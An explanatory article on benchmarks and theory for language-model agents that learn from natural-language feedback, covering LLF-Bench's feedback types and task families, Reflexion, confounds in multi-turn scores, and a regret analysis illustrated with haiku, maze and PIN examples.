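# Benchmarks for language-model agents that learn from natural-language feedback

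## What it means to learn from feedback in words

In learning from language feedback (LLF), an agent attempts a task, receives a comment on the attempt in ordinary language, and tries again. The agents are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore write answers, computer code or commands. The comment may be a bare verdict, an explanation, a hint or a correction. An LLF benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to measure whether a model does better after reading the comments.

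*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) named this setting and introduced its one unusual rule, that the agent never sees its numerical reward. The software that runs a task computes a reward for each action, but only the researchers see it, when they score the agent. The agent has to rely on feedback in words, as a coding assistant does when its user asks for a change, dislikes part of the result and complains. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop of proposal, feedback and revision as the dominant way people use agents today.

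### One haiku, four responses

A haiku has three lines, of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose a model writes this one:

> Rain on the tin roof
> the cat sleeps by the door
> morning comes slowly

The middle line has only six syllables. LLF-Bench includes this very task: a program counts the syllables with the help of a pronouncing dictionary and comments line by line. A teacher, human or machine, could respond in at least four ways:

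- a score of 2/3, because two of the three lines fit the pattern;
- "line two is wrong";
- "line two is one syllable short";
- a corrected line, "the old cat sleeps by the door".

These kinds of feedback differ widely in how much they leave the model to work out. If a model counts syllables badly but knows that exactly one line of its haiku is off by one syllable, the score leaves six possible errors, since any of the three lines could be too long or too short. "Line two is wrong" reduces these to two, and "Line two is one syllable short" identifies the error, though the model still has to work out how to add the syllable. If the feedback is the corrected line, the model only has to copy it, and it can do that without learning anything useful for the next haiku.

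Feedback is useful only where the model would otherwise make mistakes. A model that counted syllables perfectly would need no feedback on its haiku, because it could check the poem against the rule itself. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) describes the haiku as a challenging task for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models in 2023, so feedback could help them.

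Their paper also supplies a useful word. Feedback is directional if it shows which way to change the answer, and "line two is one syllable short" qualifies. "Line two is wrong" does not. Their everyday example is coffee. A customer who complains that it is too hot has given the barista a direction, if not an exact temperature. A customer who complains that the temperature is not quite right has only picked out temperature from among acidity, roast, sweetness and the rest. That is still more than a low rating would convey. (LLF-Bench sorts feedback differently, into five types, according to whether it rates, explains or advises.)

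### The agent loop

An LLF task begins with an instruction to the student, the model that attempts the task. The student acts, for example by writing a poem or choosing a door in a maze, and the action may change the environment. The student then receives an observation of the resulting state, along with feedback from the teacher, the person or system that writes it, and acts again. One action and the response to it make up a turn.

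Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the loop in one line:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here C(t) is the context, all the text the model reads before turn t. The action is a(t), the response to it is o(t), and ⊕ means "append". So before its third attempt at the haiku, the model reads the instruction, its first poem, the comment on that poem, its second poem and the comment on that one.

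In in-context learning, or learning within the conversation, the agent learns only from the text added to its transcript. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it continues any text, stay the same from the first turn to the last. If someone deletes the transcript, the agent loses what it learned.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) divides most earlier methods into those that put feedback into later prompts or an external memory and those that use it to train the model's weights. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, training a model's weights so that it becomes better at learning within a conversation. They had first tested GPT-5 and several Gemini 2.5 models, all since superseded, without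 changing their weights, and found that many hard problems remained unsolved after several turns of a teacher's feedback.

### Bandit feedback

An older problem in machine learning helps explain why feedback in words can be more useful than a number. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. Each pull reveals that machine's reward and nothing about the others. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback, meaning that the learner observes only the reward for the action it chose. A news site that shows a reader one headline is in the same position. It learns whether the reader clicked, but not whether the reader would have clicked on a different headline. To find out, it has to explore by showing some headlines that may well be worse.

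In other problems, the result of one action also gives information about some of the untried actions, which Slivkins calls partial feedback. For example, a shop that sells an app at $5 can infer that the same customer would also have bought it at $4, and if the customer refuses to pay $5, that $6 would have failed too. An investor who buys one stock and reads the closing prices of all of them has full feedback.

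Feedback in words can turn a problem like the news site's into one more like the shop's. A score of 2/3 describes one poem. An agent that knows how the score is calculated can infer a little more from it, but the basic bandit model doesn't allow for such knowledge. "Line two is one syllable short" rules out every poem with that second line. It also implies that any poem that keeps the other two lines and puts seven syllables between them will have the right syllable count, even if nobody has written it yet. Cheng and colleagues criticize rewards more generally for compressing everything a teacher might want to convey into a single value.

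### Regret and success rate

To compare agents one needs a measure, and the literature uses two that can disagree.

Regret is the total reward lost, over all turns, compared with always taking the best action. If the best possible reward is R* and the agent earns R(t) at turn t, then

Regret(T) = (R* − R(1)) + (R* − R(2)) + … + (R* − R(T)),

averaged over chance. Xu and colleagues use this definition for LLF, where the agent runs up regret without ever seeing the rewards behind it.

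In the haiku example, the reward is the share of correct lines, so R* = 1. One agent sees only its score. It gets 2/3 on the first turn, changes line three by mistake and drops to 1/3, then works out what happened and gets 1. Its regret is 1/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 1. Another agent starts with the same poem and also gets 2/3, but is told that line two is one syllable short. It gets 1 on each of the next two turns, so its regret is 1/3.

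Theorists mostly care how regret grows with the number of turns, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per turn shrinks towards zero, and the agent is learning in a fairly strong sense. Regret guarantees can also be used to compare kinds of feedback. Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, compare a learner that sees the reward of every action with one that sees only the reward of its own, which is called bandit feedback. With k actions, the guarantees are of order √(T log k) for the first learner and √(kT) for the second. For 100 actions and 10,000 turns, these are about 215 and 1,000, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

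Most of Mannor and Shamir's paper is about the cases in between, where an action reveals something about certain others. A user who clicks on one advert for a holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked on a similar one. If 100 adverts fall into five such groups, and one click gives a good enough estimate for its whole group, the problem is about as hard as one with five adverts (again ignoring logarithmic factors). The difficulty depends on how many actions remain uninformative about one another. A good comment could reduce that number, although the side information in their model always concerns rewards, and a comment can also concern other things, such as where the mistake is in a chain of reasoning.

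Benchmark builders mostly report success rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves within a given number of turns. Suppose an agent gets ten haiku assignments and solves four on the first turn, two more on the second and one more on the third. Its success rate is 40% after one turn, 60% after two and 70% after three. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) write these figures as acc@1, acc@2 and acc@3 in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*

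Success rate is easy to read, but it doesn't show how well an agent did before it solved the task. Both agents in the regret example solve their haiku within three turns, so they tie at that point, even though one of them blundered on the way. Since a solved task stays solved, this kind of success rate can never fall with more turns. It is almost certain to rise, so a rise alone is not evidence of learning.

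### Reflexion, an early agent of this kind

An agent that learns from comments has to understand them first. If it must also learn English during the experiment, the experiment mostly measures how well it does that. Cheng and colleagues give this as the main reason learning from language feedback (LLF) had drawn so little attention before large language models. Earlier researchers did collect comments, but they tended to simplify them before a learning program could use them. Cheng and colleagues mention a 2021 project by Sumers and colleagues, which used a sentiment classifier to turn comments on a small game into a coarse signal.

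By 2023 that step was no longer necessary. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent from three parts, each of which could be a language model. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator grades the attempt, often only as pass or fail. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt and the grade and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do instead. The note is stored in a memory that usually holds one to three notes, which the actor reads before trying again, and the weights stay fixed throughout.

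On ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household with tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. Without the notes, the same actor started over after each failure and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotPotQA, whose questions require reading several Wikipedia passages, plain retries solved none of the questions the model had missed the first time. When the model was given the right passages, reflection raised its accuracy by 14 points. Shinn and colleagues also tried showing the model its most recent attempt without a reflection. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the written reflection, so the words accounted for some of the gain.

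In Reflexion, the model writes its own feedback, with no outside teacher. On HotPotQA, the only outside information it gets is that an answer was wrong. For the headline result on ALFWorld, this information comes from a rule of thumb that triggers reflection when the agent repeats an action with the same result for more than three cycles or takes more than 30 actions. These experiments are good evidence that a model can use written feedback, but they don't show how much a teacher who knows something the model doesn't would add.

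### Three ways a score can rise

If a model's success rate climbs from 40% to 70% over three turns, it has not necessarily learned from the feedback. Cupiał and colleagues warn that at least three things can raise the rate, and that an ordinary multi-turn score mixes them together.

**Information in the feedback.** The student reads that line two is one syllable short and adds a syllable. The benchmarks are meant to measure this effect.

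Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, even without feedback. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which more than doubles its score although it has learned nothing. Each new attempt also uses more computation, which can help by itself.

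Real retries may do much worse than this calculation suggests, as the HotPotQA baseline shows. Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because the model reads its earlier failures before each new one. Gumaan tested six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that recording a failed command with its error message made the models more likely to issue that command again. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. This may not hold for much larger models, but it means that the value of another attempt has to be measured rather than calculated. The usual way to measure it is with a repeated-attempt baseline, in which the same model gets the same number of attempts without a teacher. The feedback gain is the success rate with feedback minus the baseline success rate. If the baseline in the example reached 55%,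 the feedback gain would be 15 points, not the 30 that the curve suggests.

Feedback can raise a score merely by correcting the format of an answer. In one of the task sets that Cupiał and colleagues use, the student has to return grids of numbers in a strict data format, and a correct grid in the wrong format counts as a failure. In the haiku task, a model might put "Here is your poem:" above a three-line poem and fail a check for three lines. A comment about the number of lines would fix this and raise the score without improving the poem. A repeated-attempt baseline does not remove this effect, because a student without a teacher may never find out that the format was the problem, so the correction is counted as part of the gain from feedback. Cupiał and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a broader study of their own transcripts to tell useful feedback apart from formatting artefacts.

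## LLF-Bench: eight task families with configurable feedback

Cheng and four colleagues at Microsoft Research and Stanford built LLF-Bench (pronounced "elf-bench") because they thought the benchmarks of 2023 didn't test whether agents could learn from language feedback. Some gave agents numerical rewards, and others tested planning or looking things up, which a model could often do without learning anything new. The team released LLF-Bench in December 2023 and presented it at a workshop on language-model agents the next year. It is a free software package with eight families of tasks, from writing poems to steering a robot arm, and a program provides the feedback in every family. Researchers can switch kinds of feedback on and off while keeping the task the same.

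### One episode in a maze

An episode is one run through a task. In the gridworld family, for example, the agent looks for treasure in a set of connected rooms. Suppose it starts in a hall with doors to the north and east. The north door leads to a library, and the treasure is in a study east of the library. The east door leads to a pantry, which has another door south to a cellar with no other exit. The best route is north, then east.

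The researcher chooses the task and the kinds of feedback, and the program sets up the rooms. It then gives the agent an instruction and an observation. The instruction explains the goal, what the possible actions mean and how to phrase an answer. The observation describes the current room, including its objects and doors. Neither includes the treasure's location.

Suppose the agent goes east. The program moves it to the pantry and returns a new observation, feedback on the move, a numerical reward, and two markers that show whether the agent has solved the task and whether it has run out of turns. The researcher's code passes the observation and the feedback to the agent and keeps the reward for scoring. The agent then goes west, north and east, and finds the treasure with its fourth action. If it had not found the treasure within 20 actions, the episode would have ended in failure.

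LLF-Bench includes a numerical reward because Cheng and colleagues built it on OpenAI Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from such rewards. This makes scoring automatic and lets researchers run ordinary reinforcement-learning programs on the same tasks. The reward is hidden from the agent only by convention, since the software returns it at every step and the researcher's code has to withhold it. Even then, the agent may learn its reward from the feedback, because one type of feedback states it in words.

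### The five types and their combinations

Cheng and colleagues define five atomic types of feedback, each with a short code. The examples below illustrate these types for the map above and are not quoted from the benchmark.

| Code | Type | What it conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | reward | how well the agent is doing, as a score or a verdict | "Your reward for this move is 0." |
| hp | hindsight positive | why a past action was good | "Going north was right, because it brought you closer to the treasure." |
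| hn | hindsight negative | why a past action was bad | "Going east was a mistake, because it took you away from the treasure." |
| fp | future positive | an action worth taking next | "Go back through the west door." |
| fn | future negative | an action to avoid next | "Don't go through the south door." |

Researchers can choose any subset of the five types or use one of three composite settings:

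- **All** is the default. The agent gets every type that the family supports, where it applies. In the pantry it might read: "Your reward for this move is 0. Going east was a mistake, because it took you away from the treasure. Go back through the west door, and don't go through the south door."
- **Mixed** draws a random subset of the types at each step. The agent might read only "Don't go through the south door" in the pantry and only its reward in the next room.
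- **None** leaves the feedback empty. The agent still reads the observation, such as "You are in a pantry with doors to the west and south."

How much a type of feedback reveals depends on the situation. The pantry has two doors, so a warning about one is enough to show the agent which to take. In a room with four doors, the same warning leaves three options. A future positive comment names a good door however many there are, so an agent that gets one at every step can reach the treasure by following the feedback, without learning anything about the rooms.

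### Where the types come from

The feedback types come from research on teaching. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) reviewed more than 100 publications on feedback meant to help learners improve by changing how they think or behave. It uses an older division of such feedback into verification, which tells learners whether an answer is right, and elaboration, which gives them information to guide them towards a right answer. Reward feedback in LLF-Bench is close to verification. The other four types are elaboration, and Cheng and colleagues separate them by time (past or future) and by whether the action is good or bad.

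This sorting leaves out a distinction that matters to teachers. Shute lists hints and correct answers as different kinds of feedback, but LLF-Bench would count both as future positive. The same label would cover "go north" and "Look for a room with books", even though the second leaves the agent something to work out.

Shute's review also gives reasons to doubt that more feedback is always better. In two large meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), about a third of the studies found that feedback harmed learning. Another meta-analysis, of 15 experiments with computer-based or scripted teaching, found no significant relation between the amount of information in the feedback and its effect. Some of the causes Shute discusses, such as loss of motivation, are human and may not apply to language models. A 1994 experiment by Phye and Sanders is more relevant. Students who saw the correct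 answers did better on a later retention test than students who got general advice, but the experimenters found no significant difference on new tasks. An agent told which door to take is in much the same position as the students who saw the answers.

Cheng and colleagues also relate their types to those of Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, the project that used a sentiment classifier to simplify people's comments. It distinguishes three forms, here with examples about a household robot:

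- evaluative feedback, such as "Great job";
- imperative feedback, such as "You should have gone to the living room";
- descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen".

Cheng and colleagues match evaluative feedback with r, descriptive feedback with hp and hn, and imperative feedback with fp and fn, but the match is loose. Sumers and colleagues describe imperative feedback as a command in retrospect, about what the learner should have done, which is closer to hindsight (hp and hn) than to advice (fp and fn). Descriptive feedback need not concern any particular action. One teacher in their experiment wrote, "The light-blue squares are high valued." LLF-Bench has no type for general facts like this, although a program could include one in an explanation of a past action. The gap matters because a general fact can help with many later choices, while an instruction like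 "go west" helps with one.

### The eight families and the programs that teach them

The table lists the families with their horizon, the largest number of actions in an episode.

| Family | Task | Actions | Horizon | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | find the option that pays best | choice from a list | 1 | all five types |
| Poem | write a poem with set numbers of lines and syllables | text | 1 | all five types |
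| Film recommendation | suggest films or TV shows that fit a user's wishes | text | 1 | all five types |
| Optimization | find the input that makes an unknown function smallest | continuous numbers | 10 | all five types |
| Parking | park a simulated car without hitting anything | continuous numbers | 100 | r, hp, hn |
| Gridworld | find the treasure room | choice of direction | 20 | all five types |
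| ALFWorld | do household chores in a text-based game | text | 100 | all five types |
| Meta-World | move objects with a simulated robot arm | continuous numbers | 30 | r, hp, hn, fp |

In the families with a horizon of 1, an action does not change the state of the task, so each action is a complete attempt, and the agent improves over repeated rounds. In the bandit family, for instance, it has to find the best option while losing as little reward as possible on the others.

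A program produces the feedback by working out facts about the agent's action, picking sentence templates that fit and filling in the blanks. No person or language model writes feedback while the agent is working. The task families differ mainly in where the facts come from.

In the optimization family they come from calculus. The agent proposes numbers, and the program computes the gradient, which gives the function's slope in each direction at that point. It also looks at how the agent's proposal has changed since the last turn, and puts the result into words. One of the functions that Nie and colleagues used, in experiments whose code is now part of LLF-Bench, is the Booth function:

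f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)²

Its smallest value is 0, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Suppose the agent proposes (3, 3), where the function equals 20. The slopes are 20 for x₁ and 16 for x₂, so lowering either number slightly reduces the function. Directional feedback based on these slopes would be to lower both, even though x₂ is already at its best value. Gradient feedback is correct for small steps but can mislead an agent that takes a large one. In their non-directional condition, Nie and colleagues compared the two slopes and told the model only which number to change. Here that would presumably be x₁, which happens to be the one that needs changing.

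Feedback in the poem family is based on syllable counts, which the program takes from the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. In the version that Nie and colleagues tested, directional feedback included a line's syllable count and whether the model should raise or lower it, while non-directional feedback included only the number of faulty lines. The family includes haiku and tanka, which have five lines in a 5-7-5-7-7 pattern, and researchers can also set their own patterns.

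For film recommendations, the program creates a user with random preferences for the decade, the genre, the age rating and the choice between films and TV shows, and describes these preferences to the agent. It then looks up each suggested title in a film database and points out which preferences the title violates. In the parking family, the program comments on progress based on the distance to the parking space and reports collisions, but it doesn't advise the agent on what to do next.

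The program that generates ALFWorld's feedback uses an optimal trajectory (a best sequence of actions for that episode), the current reward and the list of valid commands. It is therefore a privileged teacher, meaning that it has access to the correct answer when it generates feedback. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of the templates. If an agent opens a drawer when it should have opened the fridge, the feedback may be "You made a mistake by taking the bad action", followed by the name of the action. The advice for the next step has the form "You should now take the … action".

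These sentences don't fully meet the definitions. Hindsight feedback is supposed to explain why an action was bad, but this template only names the action and labels it a mistake. The agent doesn't learn whether the drawer was the wrong place to look or the right place at the wrong time. Because the program uses a single solution, its feedback may also label an equally good route a mistake.

### Safeguards against memorised prompts

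Many language-model agents in 2023 relied on prompts their developers had written for a particular task. A developer could adjust the wording until the agent did well, and the score would reflect the developer's work as much as the agent's ability to learn. Cheng and colleagues call this prompt hacking. To discourage it, they made the instruction part of the task in all eight families, so an agent has to work from the text it gets.

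LLF-Bench also varies its wording. Each instruction and each type of feedback has about 4 to 20 paraphrased templates, some of them written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the program can pick among them at random. A message of four sentences, each picked independently, can be worded in about 256 to 160,000 ways. A researcher who needs exact repetition can fix the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) or always use the same template.

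Paraphrasing doesn't prevent an agent from memorising the solution, so several families also change the task. The bandit family shuffles its options at every reset, so remembering that the third option was best doesn't help in the next run. For some problems, it also changes the options' rewards. Gridworld can change which rooms connect, and ALFWorld can present a new chore in a new house.

In the software notes, Cheng and colleagues also write that a person should be able to tell from the instruction and observations when the task is solved, but not be able to work out the best way to solve it. The maze meets both conditions because the agent will recognise the treasure when it sees it, but can't work out from the hall which door is right.

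Under this rule, an agent that can recognise success can, in principle, solve any of these tasks without a teacher by trying things until something works. Cheng and colleagues accept this but argue that it would be inefficient. LLF-Bench should therefore measure how much sooner an agent succeeds because of the feedback, a question that Xu and colleagues later addressed in a formal theory.

LLF-Bench's instruction settings include basic, which gives the goal and the rules, and complete, which adds enough information to work out the best way to act. The complete instruction is available for the bandit and gridworld families. An agent given the basic instruction should eventually perform as well as one given the complete instruction, and the sooner it does, the better it learns.

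Some families follow the rule less well than the maze does. A model that counts syllables well can write a haiku without feedback, and one that knows enough films can satisfy the simulated user on the first try. In these tasks the feedback makes up for a weakness in the model, and a better model has less to learn. The optimization family has a different problem. Nie and colleagues noticed that models were quick to guess [0, 0] whatever the function, so for their experiments they chose four functions with their lowest point elsewhere. The eight functions in LLF-Bench include Bohachevsky's, which has its lowest point at [0, 0], so a model that makes this guess can solve it without feedback.

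### Skyline and baseline

The paper describes the tasks and the software but reports no agent results. Cheng and colleagues added results to the software's public repository in 2024. They tested simple agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and other language models. Each agent kept a growing record of its observations and feedback and read it before acting. Cheng and colleagues ran every agent in two conditions. In the "skyline" condition, the agent received all types of feedback, which typically provide enough information for a nearly optimal solution. In the "baseline" condition, it received only the reward and the two hindsight types.

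Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the repository's notes that describes the method but lacks the tables of scores. That description is enough to determine part of what the scores could mean.

Both the skyline and the baseline include feedback, so the difference between their scores measures the value of adding advice about future actions to a reward and an explanation. Measuring how much the agent gained from feedback as a whole would require a baseline of repeated attempts with the feedback set to "none", an option that the paper describes as a debugging aid. The parking family supports only r, hp and hn, so its skyline and baseline are identical and any difference in their scores is due to chance.

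The number of episodes matters too. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for 10 episodes per family, except in ALFWorld, where the problems vary so much that they used 50. The other models got 50 episodes everywhere. For gridworld, ALFWorld and Meta-World the score is a success rate, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of episodes. At a success rate of 50%, this is about 16 percentage points for 10 episodes and 7 for 50. For the difference between two such conditions of 10 episodes each, it is about 22 points. A small benefit from advice would be invisible in the GPT-4 results for gridworld, and even a difference of 30 points would be weak evidence.

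### How far templates are from real teachers

Feedback from templates takes almost no effort to produce, so researchers can run thousands of episodes, and anyone with the same software and seed can get the same feedback. Researchers can also remove the explanations and leave the rest of the message unchanged to find out what the explanations contribute, which would be hard to arrange with human teachers.

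Cheng and colleagues contrast this with MINT, another benchmark from 2023, in which a language model writes the feedback. They object that model-written feedback costs more, makes the results less stable and does not easily capture the variety of human feedback. The last objection also applies to their own method, because twenty paraphrases of a sentence all make the same point in the same detail.

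Xi and colleagues found that wording alone can greatly affect performance, at least for small agents. They trained agents on recorded runs in four simulated environments, including ALFWorld with LLF-Bench's templates. Agents that saw one wording of each template scored an average of 47.81%, compared with 57.95% for agents that saw many GPT-4 rewrites (200 per template for ALFWorld). Xi and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the teacher during testing because people, their preferred choice, were too expensive.

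GPT-4 therefore wrote both the varied training sentences and the test feedback, which may have favoured the agents trained on its style. An additional test in HomeGrid, a simulated house on a grid, allows a rough check. Agents trained on templates scored 0.285 with GPT-4's feedback and 0.325 with the templates they knew. Agents trained on varied sentences scored 0.442 with GPT-4's feedback. Familiar wording thus closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two groups. Large language models have read far more text than these agents and should cope better with unfamiliar phrasing, so the result supports keeping the paraphrases in LLF-Bench switched on but doesn't show how much they matter for a modern model.

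Human feedback differs more in what people choose to say than in how they phrase it. Sumers and colleagues recorded 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent messages after each of ten rounds. By an automatic classification, 63% of the rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and only 6% imperative. Imperative feedback may have been rare because it was easier to describe a valuable shape than to spell out the best route. People might well give more commands in ALFWorld, where the next step is something like "open the fridge".

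The teachers also changed their feedback as the game went on, moving from descriptions to praise and criticism as their partners improved. LLF-Bench doesn't adapt its feedback this way. Its default setting sends every applicable type at every step, and its mixed setting chooses at random. Some of the human teachers also misunderstood the game, sent irrelevant messages or grew frustrated with partners who didn't listen. Sumers and colleagues kept those messages in their data because an agent that learns from people will have to deal with them too.

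## What theory predicts about richer feedback

Researchers can switch explanations and suggestions on and off in LLF-Bench, but its builders had no way to calculate in advance how much either should help. In *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) developed a theory that allows this calculation for an idealised agent. They published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Three of the six authors had also built LLF-Bench.

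### Hypotheses and the verifier

The agent in this model starts with a set of hypotheses about the task it faces. One of them is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Each hypothesis must be detailed enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback a teacher would give on it. For a film recommender, a hypothesis could be that the user enjoys fantasy films made this century. For a video game, it could be the rules together with a guess at the hidden state of the game.

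In one of the simplest cases, an agent bets repeatedly on whether a bent coin will land heads or tails, and a teacher reports the result after each toss. A correct bet earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The agent considers three hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and the true rate is 70%.

The reward mapping takes a hypothesis and returns the reward that each action would earn if the hypothesis were true. Under the 70% hypothesis, a bet on heads earns 0.7 on average and a bet on tails 0.3. The agent has this mapping from the start but doesn't have the true hypothesis. For a language-model agent, Xu and colleagues suggest prompting the model to rate how good an action would be if a given description of the task were true.

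The hypothesis verifier takes an action a, the feedback o and a hypothesis η, and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the hypothesis fits the feedback. In the coin example, heads counts as 1, tails counts as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the hypothesis's probability of heads. If the feedback is tails, the loss is 0.7² = 0.49 for the true 70% hypothesis and 0.3² = 0.09 for the false 30% hypothesis, so a single toss can make the false hypothesis appear to fit better.

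The assumption of unbiased feedback keeps this from lasting. Under this assumption, the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss whatever the agent does. In the coin example, the true hypothesis of 70% has an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.37 for 30%. The teacher may be noisy, and the verifier may occasionally misread a comment, as long as the errors don't systematically favour a wrong hypothesis.

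Feedback in words needs a different verifier. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a critic complains that a story summary misses an important detail about the main character's motivation. Each hypothesis is a rubric for judging summaries, and a language model checks whether a given rubric is consistent with the complaint. The agent only has to recognise whether a comment fits a rubric, which is much easier than predicting what the critic will write.

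### The transfer eluder dimension

The transfer eluder dimension measures how many different actions such an agent might have to try before it knows the rewards. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action is independent of those before it. An action depends on the earlier ones if any two hypotheses that the feedback on those actions can't tell apart predict nearly the same reward for it, so that trying it would teach the agent almost nothing about that reward. Otherwise, the action is independent.

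Formally, an action a is ε-transfer dependent on a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, oᵢ, η)] − m(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r(a; η) − r(a; η′)| ≤ ε.

Here oᵢ is feedback on aᵢ, drawn as if η′ were true, and E is the average over that feedback. m(aᵢ) is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis could have on that feedback, r(a; η) is the reward for a under η, and ε is a small tolerance. The dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-transfer dependent on the actions before it.

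Subtracting m removes the part of the loss that comes from luck. For the coin, m is 0.21, which leaves 0.04 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.16 for the 30% one. These are the squares of 0.2 and 0.4, the errors in the rewards the two hypotheses predict. A hypothesis that fits the feedback on one kind of bet therefore also predicts the right reward for the other, and the dimension is 1. The agent still needs many tosses to average out luck, but it would learn just as much by making the same bet every time.

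The name comes from the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that see their rewards. Their version sums squared differences in reward. Xu and colleagues replaced these with the verifier's loss, so their dimension measures how well information carries over from feedback to reward.

### Four kinds of feedback on a four-digit PIN

Xu and colleagues' main example is a mathematical solution with L steps. Each step has S possible lines of reasoning, one of them right, and the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A four-digit PIN is the same problem with L = 4 and S = 10, and the attempts are easier to count. The table shows Xu and colleagues' dimension for four kinds of feedback and the number of attempts a careful agent needs, including the successful one.

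| Feedback after a wrong attempt | Dimension | Most attempts, 4 digits | Average, 4 digits | Most attempts, 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only that the attempt is wrong | O(S^L) | 10,000 | about 5,000 | 100 million |
| position of the first wrong step | O(S × L) | 37 | 19 | 73 |
| correction of the first wrong step | O(L) | 5 | 4.6 | 9 |
| the full solution | O(1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

O(L) means at most a fixed multiple of L, and O(1) means at most a fixed number. The averages are for a random PIN and an agent that guesses at random but never repeats a digit or code already shown to be wrong.

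An agent that is told only whether each code is right has to try the codes one by one. Suppose the PIN is 7294, the agent starts with 0000, and the teacher points out the first wrong digit after each failure. The agent changes only the first digit until it reaches 7000, when the teacher points out the second digit instead. It works through the remaining digits in the same way and opens the lock on its 23rd attempt. In the worst case, it fails nine times for each of the four digits and succeeds on attempt 37. If the teacher also supplies the right digit, each failure corrects one digit, so the agent fails at most four times. If the teacher reveals the whole PIN after the first failure, the agent only has to copy it.

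Each failure reduces the reward by 1 point, so the worst-case regrets are 9,999, 36, 4 and 1. Most of the drop in regret comes from learning where the first mistake is, which replaces the product 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 with the sum 10 + 10 + 10 + 10.

Xu and colleagues' proof for the second row is similar. They group the wrong solutions by the position of the first error. If two solutions in the same group have the same wrong step at that position, feedback on one shows that the other is wrong too. Each position therefore allows at most S informative actions, and the total is at most S × L + 1. For the PIN this is 41, slightly more than 37 because the proof doesn't use the fact that one of the ten digits is right.

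However, this proof holds the true solution fixed, while the definition allows a different pair of hypotheses for each action in the list. For example, suppose the list contains the 9,000 codes that don't end in 9. For any code in it, such as 7294, one hypothesis can be that the PIN is 7294 and the other that it is 7299. Both imply the same first error for every other code in the list, but they disagree about the reward for 7294. All 9,000 codes are therefore independent, so the dimension is at least 9,000 under the literal definition. A similar list, with one code for each possible set of first three digits, gives a dimension of at least 1,000 for corrections.

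The gap closes if one hypothesis in each pair has to be the true one. Xu and colleagues' proof of their regret guarantee uses only such pairs, so the guarantee also holds for this narrower definition. The attempt numbers in the table come from direct counting and don't depend on either definition.

Xu and colleagues also match the four rows, in order, with LLF-Bench's reward, hindsight negative, hindsight positive and future positive types. The match is only approximate. The corrections in the third row recommend a better action instead of praising a past one, which makes them closer to future positive. For the PIN, hindsight positive feedback might be "your first two digits were right". If the teacher always praises every digit before the first error, this implies that the third digit was wrong, so the feedback belongs in the second row. LLF-Bench's hindsight positive setting would therefore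 not test the third row.

Counting also works for feedback that the table leaves out. If the teacher marks every wrong digit, the agent can work on all positions at once and needs at most 10 attempts, however long the PIN is. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the answer is a string of zeros and ones, and such marks reveal all of it after one attempt because a wrong 0 can only be a 1. Directional feedback on the first wrong digit, such as "too high", lets the agent halve the remaining options each time. It then fails at most three times per digit, so a four-digit PIN takes at most 13 attempts. Steps in a proof have no such order, so this method does not always apply.

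S is best understood as the number of options the agent has to take seriously, and it should be smaller for a more capable model. Suppose a model can narrow each of four steps to two candidates. In the worst case it needs 16 attempts with only verdicts, 5 with the position of the first error, 5 with corrections and 2 with the full solution. A correction helps no more than the position of the error here, because only one alternative is left. The theory therefore predicts that corrections lose their advantage over error locations as students improve, while students given only verdicts can still need many attempts if the task has many steps.

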